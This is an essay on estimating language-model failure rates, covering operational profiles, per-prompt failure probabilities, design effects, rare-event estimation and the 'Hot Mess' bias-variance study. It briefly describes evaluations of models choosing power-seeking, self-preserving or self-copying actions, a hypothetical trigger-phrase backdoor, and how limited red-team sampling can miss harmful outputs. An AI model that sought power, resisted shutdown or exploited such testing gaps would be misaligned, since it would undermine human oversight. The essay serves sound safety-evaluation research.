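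Testers can avoid the mistake by setting the program's clock to random dates. One day in 1,461 is a leap day, so a tester who tried 300 random dates would miss the flaw 81% of the time. The tester could then conclude only that the program fails on less than 1% of days, and that conclusion would be correct. Ruling out a flaw as rare as the leap-day one would take about 4,400 dates.

This works only if the testers know that the date is an input. Ladkin concedes that unrecognised inputs are a practical problem. In a North Sea experiment he describes, researchers jammed GPS signals around a ship, and its radar stopped working. The radar's manufacturer said that it did not use GPS, but one small component turned out to rely on GPS timing. Any reliability figure based on use with a good GPS signal would have been misleading, and nobody would have known why. Ladkin argues that developers of critical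 systems must therefore know exactly what inputs their software takes. This is good advice, though it means that the statistics depend on the kind of design analysis that Leveson recommends.

Ladkin answers that Daniels and Tudor never say what counts as a trial for the program that fails when its counter overflows. Each run changes the counter, so the runs are not independent. Developers normally avoid this by resetting the memory before each run. When they cannot, Ladkin and Littlewood suggest treating everything between one reset and the next as a single trial, with the whole sequence of inputs as its input. On that definition, 65,535 correct runs are part of one unfinished trial rather than 65,535 successes.

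The same definition helps with the objection that a million one-hour runs are little evidence about a two-hour run. Ladkin replies that running one copy for a million trials is nearly the same Bernoulli process as running a million copies for one trial each. He is right if every trial starts afresh, but Daniels and Tudor were worried about software whose trials do not. If an AI agent works for three days and its memory builds up throughout, the whole three-day run is one trial, and a tester needs about 300 such runs to show a failure rate below 1%.

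Ladkin sees no special problem with Easter eggs as long as people trigger them at random, since the failures then count towards the rate like any others. He grants that modelling becomes difficult if the triggers are not random, and he does not say how to overcome this. He also dismisses Daniels and Tudor's point that defects cluster in a few components, because black-box testing counts failures regardless of where the faults are.

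Littlewood and Strigini agree that the safety record of airliner software is extraordinary, but they object that appealing to 30 years of experience is itself a loose statistical argument. To make it properly, Daniels and Tudor would have to show that most of these systems achieved 10^−9, that following DO-178C was the reason, and how likely the next aircraft is to achieve it too. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper gives a formula for the last step. If a method has succeeded on all n projects so far, an observer with no other information should give it a chance of (n + 1)/(n + 2) on the next. After 20 successes out of 20, this is 21/22, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of missing the target, far from the near-certainty that a figure of 10^−9 suggests.

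In their replies, Littlewood and Strigini accept that nobody can demonstrate 10^−9 before a system enters service, and they expect this to remain true. They also accept that the Bernoulli model does not always fit, but point to more general models that let p change over time. Ladkin, also in reply, agrees that engineers cannot simply look up their operating hours in Annex D and claim a safety level. Consultants tell him that their clients often want to do this.

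They do not concede that engineers would be better off without the statistics. Ladkin describes a colleague's company whose industrial sensors had gone decades without a software failure. The developers had written the software before IEC 61508 existed, so the standard would nominally require them to rewrite it for any new safety-critical use. That would replace a program that has a long record with one that has almost none. To argue against the rewrite, the developers would need to put a value on the old program's record.

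### The same program under different profiles

The statisticians' view depends heavily on the operational profile. In the 2015 thread, Ladkin pointed out that if a program succeeds on at least one input and fails on at least one other, changing how often the inputs arrive can put its reliability anywhere between 0% and 100%. In the formula for p, this means changing D and leaving F alone. The shop's chatbot fails on 1% of messages when 1% of them mention gift cards. If the shop moves it to a helpline for gift-card holders, it will fail on nearly every message, even though its weights and its flaw haven't changed. Littlewood and Strigini similarly wrote in 1993 that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that they knew of no way to convert a rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

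Ladkin and Littlewood therefore insist that future inputs must have the same distribution as the tested ones, not merely a similar one. They give the example of software with a maintenance mode that opens only after a particular combination of inputs. That combination never appears in the supplier's records of normal use. A new customer's usage differs from those records only in this one input, which the customer's equipment occasionally produces. Each time it does, the software stops doing its job.

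They also say that for an operating system, which may never receive exactly the same sequence of inputs twice, future inputs would have to repeat the recorded sequences exactly. This is stricter than the derivation requires. The 3/p bound also covers inputs that were never tested, provided that the testers sampled at random from the distribution that future inputs will follow. This matters for language models, since few customers send the same message word for word. But the bound no longer holds once the distribution changes. A shop's language model could answer 3 million questions correctly in a row, enough to claim a failure rate below one in a million, and then give wrong advice to 1% of customers in the week the shop starts selling gift cards.

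## The case that sampling gives each prompt its own failure probability

In the statisticians' formula, every input has a fixed result, but a prompt to a sampling model does not. The formula needs one change to cover this. Let p(x) be the share of prompt x in the operational profile (D(x) in the earlier formula), and let q(x) be its per-prompt failure probability, the chance that a fresh run fails. The overall failure rate is then

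R = Σ_x p(x) · q(x)

In ordinary deterministic software, q(x) is always 0 or 1, but in a language model it can be anything in between. Suppose 1% of the messages to the shop's chatbot mention gift cards, and the shop switches from greedy decoding to sampling. The chatbot now gives wrong advice on 30% of runs when a message mentions gift cards and on 0.1% of runs otherwise. R is then 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.4%.

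### Prompts that fail only sometimes

Intermediate values of q would matter little if they were rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) looked for them using 313 requests from StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests that a model should refuse. They gave each request to five small models, once with greedy decoding and 10,000 times at T = 1, and had another language model judge whether the answers were harmful.

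| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

So for most of these requests, Llama-3.1-8B had a small but nonzero q, which a test with one greedy answer per request would have missed.

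Mistakes by the judge could explain some of this effect. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a request that never got a harmful answer would still have a 63% chance of at least one flag. But even if every flag on Olmo-3-7B was a mistake, the judge wrongly flagged only about two of that model's answers in 100,000. At that rate, mistakes would account for about 18 percentage points of Llama-3.1-8B's 74%, unless Llama's refusals are harder to judge.

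### The seed as an input

Since a sampling model is deterministic once the seed is fixed, F can take the seed as a second input: F(x, s) is 1 if the model fails on prompt x with seed s, and 0 otherwise. If u(s) is the probability of seed s, then

q(x) = Σ_s u(s) · F(x, s)

In other words, q(x) is the share of seeds on which the model fails. Putting this into the formula for R gives Ladkin and Littlewood's formula again, without any new theory.

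The seed is the only input whose distribution engineers know by design. They have to estimate how often customers mention gift cards, and that rate can change next week. But they choose the generator that supplies the seeds, and customers can't make some seeds more common by changing what they buy. If each run gets a fresh seed, repeated runs of one prompt from the same starting state are also a true Bernoulli process, with the generator serving the same purpose as stirring the balls well in the urn model.

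The weights, the prompt and the sampling settings fix q(x), just as a circuit diagram fixed the wiring of the relief valve's lights. So q(x) is a standing fact about the design, but it is also a probability, and it has a value even if no customer ever sends the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that a standing fact about a design has no frequency.

The overall rate R still depends on customers through p(x), though sampling can narrow its range. R is a weighted average of the q values, so it must lie between the smallest and the largest. For deterministic software with at least one flaw, these limits are 0 and 1, which is why Ladkin could say that a change of profile might put reliability anywhere. If a sampling model's q values all lie between 0.5% and 2%, no change in the mix of those prompts can move R outside that range.

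This account of q(x), the failure probability of prompt x, requires the operator to draw a fresh seed for each run. If a service reuses one fixed seed, or stores its first answer to a prompt and returns it whenever the prompt is repeated, every q(x) becomes 0 or 1. Changing the temperature can alter every q(x) at once, and rounding differences between batches add variation whose distribution nobody designed.

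### Two models with the same failure rate

Two models can have the same R and fail in different ways. Model A fails on every prompt 1% of the time, so q(x) = 0.01 for all x. Model B always fails on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, so q(x) is 1 for those prompts and 0 for all others. If testers draw prompts at random from the operational profile, both models have an average failure rate of 1%.

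| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 prompts tried once each: chance of seeing no failure | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Ten tries per prompt: share of prompts with at least one failure | 9.6% | 1% |
| 50 prompts tried 20 times each: chance of seeing no failure | 0.004% | 60% |
| Chance that a prompt that has just failed will fail again | 1% | 100% |

With one try per prompt, the two models look identical, because each run has a 1% chance of failure. With ten tries, model A fails at least once on 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% of prompts, while model B still fails on 1% of them, because its result for a given prompt is the same on every try.

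The third row should concern testers, because both tests with 1,000 runs cost about the same. Model A produces no failures in 1,000 runs with probability 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. With 50 prompts, however, model B has only 50 chances to meet a prompt on which it fails, so the probability that all 1,000 runs are clean is 0.99^50, or about 60%, even though the model fails on one prompt in 100.

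The last row suggests an easy way to tell the models apart. A tester who tries 1,000 prompts once will see about ten failures from either model and can then rerun only those prompts. All ten will fail again on model B, and probably none will on model A. The difference also matters to customers, because someone who gets a bad answer from model A can ask again and get a good one 99% of the time, while model B will fail every time on the same prompt.

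### What repeated runs are worth

Real models lie somewhere between A and B, and statisticians describe where a model lies using the correlation r between runs of the same prompt. For failures, r is the variance of q across prompts divided by R(1 − R), the total variance of a single result. In model A, q doesn't vary, so r = 0. In model B, the variance of q is 0.01 × 0.99, which equals R(1 − R), so r = 1.

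The correlation determines how much information repeated runs add. The design effect is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if every run were independent. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. With m runs per prompt,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

The effective sample size is the number of runs divided by the design effect, and it tells us how many independent runs would be equally informative. For 50 prompts tried 20 times each, the design effect is 1 for model A and 20 for model B, so the 1,000 runs give as much information as 1,000 independent runs for model A but only 50 for model B.

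*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people in their answers, used 2,400 runs, an average of 20 per prompt. Results from the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, which gives a design effect of 1 + 19 × 0.258 = 5.9. The 2,400 runs therefore gave only about as much information as 407 independent runs.

Suppose a safety test with the same correlation produced no failures in 1,000 runs, also with 20 per prompt. Those runs would be equivalent to about 169 independent runs. By the 3/p rule, the testers could claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate was below about 1.8%, whereas treating all 1,000 runs as independent would give 0.3%. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that putting an effective sample size into such a formula is only a first approximation. It recommends a beta-binomial model, which treats each prompt's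 q as a draw from a flexible distribution between 0 and 1 and then models the number of failures given that q. With either approach, the testers have to get r from somewhere else, because a test with no failures provides no information about how failures cluster.

More repeats can't make up for too few prompts. As m grows, the effective sample size per prompt approaches but never exceeds 1/r, so with a correlation of 0.258, repeated runs of one prompt are never equivalent to more than about four independent runs. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated the same items ten times each. On one benchmark, the correlations ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, making ten ratings equivalent to between 1.81 and 1.07 independent ones. At temperature zero, a language model's behavior comes close to model B. *GYROval* had 6,750 such runs, 30 on each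 of 225 items, and treating them all as independent would have made the standard error about 5.5 times too small (roughly the square root of 30).

The best way to estimate R from a fixed number of runs is therefore to use a different prompt for each run. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this result for a related average, assuming that extra prompts are freely available. But one run per prompt gives almost no information about any single q(x) and can't distinguish model A from model B. Measuring both how often a model fails and whether its failures are concentrated requires running some prompts more than once.

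Evaluators also need to report how many of the responses to each prompt were harmful. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* discusses a test of Claude 2 in which Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful responses to four of the prompts. Counted by prompt, this gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate. But users receive individual responses, and the published figures are not enough to calculate the rate per response. That rate was 0.24% (4 in 1,640) in the test if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, and 1.2% if all five responses to each were harmful.

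### Probabilities too small to count

Counting failures works well when q is 1% but badly when it is one in 100,000. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), a reliable estimate in the second case takes around a million samples for a single prompt. Such small values can still matter. The same paper cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of a dangerous answer, there would be about 2,500 such answers daily.

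In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, an early attempt to estimate very small probabilities, Wu and Hilton (2024) used greedy decoding, so every q was 0 or 1 and all the randomness came from the prompts. They defined eight prompt distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, in which each token was independent of the others, and asked how often a small model would choose a particular token next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random prompts and selected tokens with probabilities between 10^−9 and 10^−5. Their estimation methods had to approximate these probabilities using only about 65,000 runs, too few in most cases for ordinary sampling of prompts to produce the token even once.

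The more successful methods used importance sampling. The experimenter draws prompts from a substitute distribution in which the failure is common, then corrects for the change. If a prompt is 1,000 times as common in the substitute as in the original distribution, each failure on it counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The average still correctly estimates the failure rate under the original distribution, and far more of the runs are informative.

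Importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find a prompt that triggers the failure. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work, gives the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash (a scrambled code) of its input. Finding an input that produces a particular code is practically impossible, but its probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random. For this reason, Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes before its logits) and extrapolating from it to estimate the rare event's probability. This was less accurate than importance sampling but more accurate than ordinary sampling.

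### Forecasting from the largest values

Wu and Hilton's random strings are a long way from the prompts that people send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used realistic prompts and let q take values between 0 and 1. They call q the "elicitation probability". A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts wants to know how bad the worst prompt will be among 100,000. Their method has four steps:

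1. Measure q for each test prompt.
2. Convert each q into a score, ψ = −log(−log q). Probabilities are confined between 0 and 1, but the score can take any value: it is about −3.1 for q = 10^−10, −2.4 for q = 10^−5 and 0.4 for q = 0.5.
3. Take the ten highest scores. Plot each against the logarithm of the share of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1 in 100,000, read off the score and convert it back into a probability with q = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

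A straight line on this plot means that the exponent of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has q = 10^−8 and the worst in 1,000 has q = 10^−6. The exponent has shrunk to three-quarters of its previous size, so the forecast is 10^−4.5 (about 1 in 32,000) for the worst in 10,000 and 10^−3.4 (about 1 in 2,400) for the worst in 100,000. The developer has predicted a fairly serious failure probability without seeing any prompt with a failure probability above one in a million.

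The justification comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and other maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. For the Gumbel family, the plot in step 3 becomes a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues suggest that language models belong to this family, by analogy with how regularly models improve with more training. The theory doesn't guarantee this, but they check the forecasts against data.

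For the main check, they had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological topics and divided the prompts into small test sets and larger simulated deployments. They forecast three quantities:

- Worst-query risk: the largest q among the n deployment prompts.
- Behaviour frequency: the share of prompts whose q is above some threshold, such as 0.5.
- Aggregate risk: the chance of at least one failure if each prompt runs once, which is 1 − Π(1 − q(x_i)).

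The risk across many prompts can be high even if each prompt is unlikely to cause a failure. For example, 100,000 prompts that each have a failure probability of one in 100,000 give a 63% chance of at least one failure.

The forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when the method forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. If the 72% and the 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Some of those errors may be harmless, since many of the true values were so small that a large relative error would make no practical difference. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, and the method underestimated the risk 34%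 of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

Most of these results measured the probability of one fixed sentence that revealed the dangerous information, which a computer can calculate in a single pass without sampling. A model can express the same information in many other ways, so this figure is smaller than the true chance of a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling at least 100 answers per prompt and checking for a telltale keyword. The average error in worst-query risk fell to 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. These prompts had much higher values of q, since 100 samples are too few to measure a q far below 1%.

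Jones and colleagues also tested whether different standing instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying actions in multiple-choice questions. The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge uncertainty about how far this result applies outside multiple-choice questions.

The paper lists several other limits. A forecast based on ten prompts can change a lot depending on which prompts the test happens to include. The forecasts never go more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test, because checking larger ones would have taken millions or billions of prompts. The method also assumes that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that users don't adapt their prompts to the model.

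Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, compares the method to measuring a lake's temperature at shallow depths and predicting how cold it is further down. The comparison also shows how the method can fail. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and measurements above it don't show the drop. Similarly, a model might have a smooth spread of small q values on ordinary prompts and a q of 1 on the one prompt in a million that contains a trigger phrase. A line through the ten worst of 1,000 ordinary prompts would give no information about the trigger.

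### Measuring one prompt at a time

Step 1 of the forecast requires a value of q for every test prompt, and measuring q takes a lot of computation when it is small. Angell and colleagues developed a method that takes less. Wu and Hilton had applied importance sampling to the prompts, but Angell and colleagues apply it to the model's answers, sampling those answers from an unsafe version of the same model.

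To make the unsafe version, they record the model's internal activations on examples of safe and unsafe text, then subtract the safe average from the unsafe one. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes, which is called activation steering, makes harmful answers much more likely. They then bring the unsafe model closer to the original, for instance by using it for only the first few tokens and the original for the rest. They sample answers from this substitute and weight each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the substitute.

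Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 runs, and the substitute gives it half the time. Each appearance in the substitute's runs counts as 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002 of a failure. In 500 runs, the answer appears about 250 times, which adds up to 0.05 failures. Dividing by 500 gives the original model's rate of one in 10,000. Someone who ran the original model 500 times would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

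The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but used only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. This check works only down to a q of about 10^−4, since 10,000 samples are too few to confirm anything much rarer. Some of the paper's estimates are far smaller, down to 5 × 10^−12, and nobody has verified them independently. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

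A second method needs no unsafe model. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) used it to study how often a tiny model trained on children's stories would continue one fixed prompt, the opening of a story about a rhinoceros, with text that is very hard to read. The method starts from one continuation, cuts it at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. It then keeps or rejects the result by a rule that favours text with a higher difficulty score. After many repetitions, the collected texts follow a tilted distribution, which multiplies each text's original probability by exp(−λφ), where φ is the difficulty score and λ sets the strength and direction of the tilt. Because the experimenters chose the tilt, they can divide it out afterwards to recover the original probabilities.

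The researchers could estimate probabilities several orders of magnitude smaller than 4.2 million ordinary samples could reveal, using about as many tokens. The smallest estimates are rough, and some changed by nearly 100% when the researchers doubled the length of the runs. The hardest texts were often long strings of one repeated syllable, yet the model gave these strings a fairly high probability. This suggests that a rare failure may require only a few unlikely tokens early on, after which the model continues the pattern with likely ones.

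Newer work extends both ideas. Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model but spend more of their samples on answers that look like they might turn harmful. Suppose they start 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and pause after a few tokens. If two look like they might turn harmful, the method copies them until there are 50, each with a weight of 0.02/50 = 0.0004, and cuts the other 98 down to 50 that share the remaining 0.98. If five of the copied answers end in failure and none of the others do, the estimate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is right on average however they group the answers, but poor grouping makes it noisier.

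Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, object that the activation-steering method needs examples of the failure, which may be as hard to find as the failure itself. They also report that the Nottingham method found no examples of events rarer than about 10^−5. Their own method gradually adjusts the model's weights until the event becomes common, then uses the adjusted model as the substitute. They tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10^−9, on two models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. For the rarest events defined by the presence of particular tokens, it needed on average less than 1/800 of the computation of ordinary sampling. They chose events whose true probabilities could be established separately, so the accuracy figures are trustworthy, but the tests don't show how well the method handles harmful behaviour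 that only a judge can recognise.

### Where the prompts come from

These methods mostly estimate the q in R = Σ p(x)q(x), and each makes its own assumption about the p.

| Work | What varies | Where the prompts come from |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompts only | Random strings of independent tokens |
| Jones and colleagues | Prompts and sampling | Model-written prompts, with the same distribution in test and deployment |
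| Angell and colleagues | Sampling, then wording | A fixed benchmark and rewordings of it |
| Dorman and colleagues | Sampling only | One fixed prompt at a time |
| Liu and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Sampling only | One fixed prompt at a time |

Angell and colleagues took a step towards studying a whole population of prompts. They had another model reword 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, estimated q for some of the rewordings, and successfully predicted the worst values among the rest. But a random split would put rewordings of nearly every request in both groups, so this was an easier test than predicting for new requests.

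The rewordings also show how much R depends on p. Asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4 had an estimated q of 9.3 × 10^−7. Asked how xenophobic beliefs could "be most potently spread", it had a q of 0.19, about 200,000 times higher. This was the most harmful of the 25 rewordings, so it is an extreme case. But if only one in 100,000 people asking this question used the second wording and everyone else used the first, the second wording would still cause about two-thirds of the harmful answers. A developer who measured q only for the common wording, however precisely, would underestimate R by a factor of about three.

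## Whether failures come from sampling noise or fixed dispositions

Real models fall between two hypothetical extremes: model A, which fails at the same low rate on every prompt, and model B, which always fails on a few prompts and never on the rest. If a model is close to A, its failure rate mostly reflects randomness in sampling, whereas if it is close to B, the rate mostly reflects which prompts it receives, as it does for ordinary software.

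### How steady refusals are

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and another model sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got more than one kind of answer, while the rest got the same kind all 20 times.

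The table gives the share of requests whose kind of answer changed between the five seeds at a single temperature.

| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |

The seed has no effect at temperature zero, so the changes in that column must come from rounding or from the judge. Larsen traced at least 9 of Qwen 2.5's 81 changes to the judge alone.

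The unstable requests, those where fewer than 16 of the 20 answers agreed, were concentrated in a few subjects. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests about copyrighted material were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. Larsen suggests that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm but not on whether reproducing a copyrighted text is harmful. This explanation is tentative because the subject labels came from a keyword search after the experiment, but the gap between the two groups is very large.

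These results seem to place the models nearer to B, with a minority of borderline prompts in between. But whether a prompt counts as steady depends on the number of runs. If a prompt gets an unusual answer 10% of the time, five runs have a 59% chance of missing it. Angell and colleagues ran each request in a different set 10,000 times on the same Llama model and got harmful answers for most of them. Many of the requests that Larsen counted as steady therefore probably have a small failure probability that 20 runs could not detect.

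Two other studies reran fixed prompts at fixed settings. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found nonzero failure probabilities in every configuration it sampled, and they stayed stable as the number of samples grew. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found the same even at conservative settings. The first study was a calibration exercise and was not meant to support claims about all prompts, but it does support treating q(x) as a stable quantity that testers can measure.

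A steady overall failure rate doesn't show whether a model's failures come from sampling noise or fixed dispositions. In Grover's arithmetic tests, the prompts told the models to output only a number. Mixtral failed to do this on 41% of problems with greedy decoding and on 43% of runs at T = 1. The first figure is a share of prompts, since greedy decoding gives each prompt one fixed result. The second could come from the same 43% of prompts failing every time or from every prompt failing 43% of the time. Of the other two models, Qwen followed the instruction on every run. OLMoE, which had no instruction tuning, failed to follow it on at least 99% of runs at every temperature, so its failure was a fixed disposition that sampling hardly affected.

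### Splitting error into bias and variance

The largest attempt to separate the two kinds of failure is by Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether advanced AI would fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. They borrowed a standard decomposition from statistics:

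error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. Statisticians usually measure both by training a model many times, but Hägele and colleagues instead ran one trained model many times on each task. They defined error-incoherence as the total variance across all questions divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

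The calculation is simplest for a task with a pass or fail result. Score a pass as 1 and a failure as 0, and suppose that the model fails with probability q. The average score falls short of 1 by q, so bias² is q². The variance of a result that is 0 with probability q and 1 otherwise is q(1 − q). The two add up to q, and

error-incoherence = q(1 − q) / q = 1 − q

A model that fails a task 30% of the time has a bias² of 0.09 and a variance of 0.21, so its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, is 70%. Across many prompts, error-incoherence is (1 − R)(1 − r), where R is the overall failure rate and r is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. This gives 99% for Model A, which has R = 0.01 and r = 0, and zero for Model B, which has r = 1. On pass-or-fail tasks, error-incoherence therefore measures how close a model is to A or B, though it also falls as failures become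 more common.

Hägele and colleagues used this squared-error version for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks graded by unit tests. For multiple-choice questions, they mainly used the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Bias is then the divergence between the right answer and the model's averaged answer, and variance is the average divergence between that averaged answer and the individual ones. Squared error gave similar results on these questions.

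They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family in the summer of 2025, so newer models have since replaced all the commercial ones. Besides SWE-bench, the tasks were:

- GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, both multiple-choice;
- questions about a model's attitude to matters such as its own survival or changes to its goals, in multiple-choice and open-ended forms;
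- a synthetic task in which small models imitated an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical bowl.

Each question got at least 30 samples, which was enough for stable averages over a whole set of questions but not necessarily for any single question. If a model misbehaves on 1% of runs of a given prompt, there is a 74% chance that 30 samples will include no misbehavior.

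### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues' clearest result was that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning. They sorted questions by the average number of tokens a model spent on them and found this rise across their tasks and models. On SWE-bench, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions the agent took. In their most extreme example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every sample when asked about being disconnected.

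Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also split each question's runs at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more incoherent.

As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became more consistent on easy MMLU questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. Gemma 3 behaved similarly on the hardest questions, but Llama 3 did not. In the synthetic task, larger models reduced their bias much faster than their variance, which Hägele and colleagues interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably.

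They also averaged o4-mini's answers on GPQA. Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E without changing the bias, and the measured variance fell at about this rate. In the 30% example, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.21 to 0.021 while bias² stayed at 0.09, so error-incoherence would fall from 70% to 19%. An agent often cannot use this remedy, because actions such as deleting a customer's files cannot be repeated and averaged.

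Averaging does not cancel errors that go in the same direction. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 models rate the teaching in transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons, then compared the ratings with those of trained observers and with how much the pupils learned. The models agreed with each other more than with the observers. Combining the models' ratings made them match pupils' learning less well, and the choice of model and prompt reliably explained only 15% of the error. Hardy and Kim suspect that the shared error comes from the models' common training data, which contains little real classroom talk. The study compared different models and prompts instead of rerunning one model, so it does not measure sampling noise, but it does show a large error that resampling, or even switching models, would probably not remove.

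### What counts as variance

Some of the variance that Hägele and colleagues measured did not come from sampling. The 30 samples for GPQA and MMLU came from ten prompts, each run three times with a different set of worked examples before the question. If a model with greedy decoding always failed with five of the sets and always succeeded with the other five, every q(x) would be 0 or 1, as in model B, yet the pass-or-fail version of error-incoherence would be 50%. The synthetic task used greedy decoding throughout, so its variance came from the different starting points. The SWE-bench and self-survival tests are better evidence about sampling, because they repeated the same task or question.

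Measuring bias also requires a known right answer. Multiple-choice questions and unit tests supply one, but a request such as "help me run my business" does not. For the open-ended questions about survival, Hägele and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and could measure only how much the answers varied. They believe their tasks did not reward the wrong behaviour. If training rewards a bad goal, they expect bias to dominate the errors of very capable models.

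In the 2026 LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM argued that "incoherence" was a misleading name for the paper's measure. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent by this measure. The measure is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how much error there is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score close to 100% incoherent, and RobertM saw no reason to conclude that such a model would not pursue harmful goals.

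The researchers replied in the comments. One conceded that the word had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise term. They also revised their blog post, which one of them admitted they had written hastily. They argued that a model like the one in the numerical example would be safer than one with the opposite pattern, because a bad goal that appeared in one run would probably not appear in the next.

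RobertM also accused the paper of selective emphasis for stating that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". Larger Gemma 3 models made more consistent errors in four of five groups of questions. A researcher answered that two of the three kinds of evidence, the synthetic task and a survey, showed incoherence rising with intelligence. But the survey asked 15 people to name or rank animals, AI models, famous humans and organisations, and the synthetic task used models with at most 5 million parameters. The remaining evidence, from full-size language models, is mixed. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship with intelligence as "inconsistent" and call the finding about long tasks the most robust.

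On SWE-bench, both error and error-incoherence rose with the number of actions, so failures became less repeatable as well as more common. One commenter thought this finding was trivial because harder tasks produce more mistakes, but more mistakes alone would lower error-incoherence. In the pass-or-fail formula, (1 − R)(1 − r) falls if R rises and r stays the same.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) offers a different explanation for the comparison within questions. A long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one, in which case the extra variation would be a property of the questions rather than the models. The experiments cannot rule this out, so they do not show that long reasoning causes inconsistency. Under either explanation, the variation is still real for someone estimating a failure rate.

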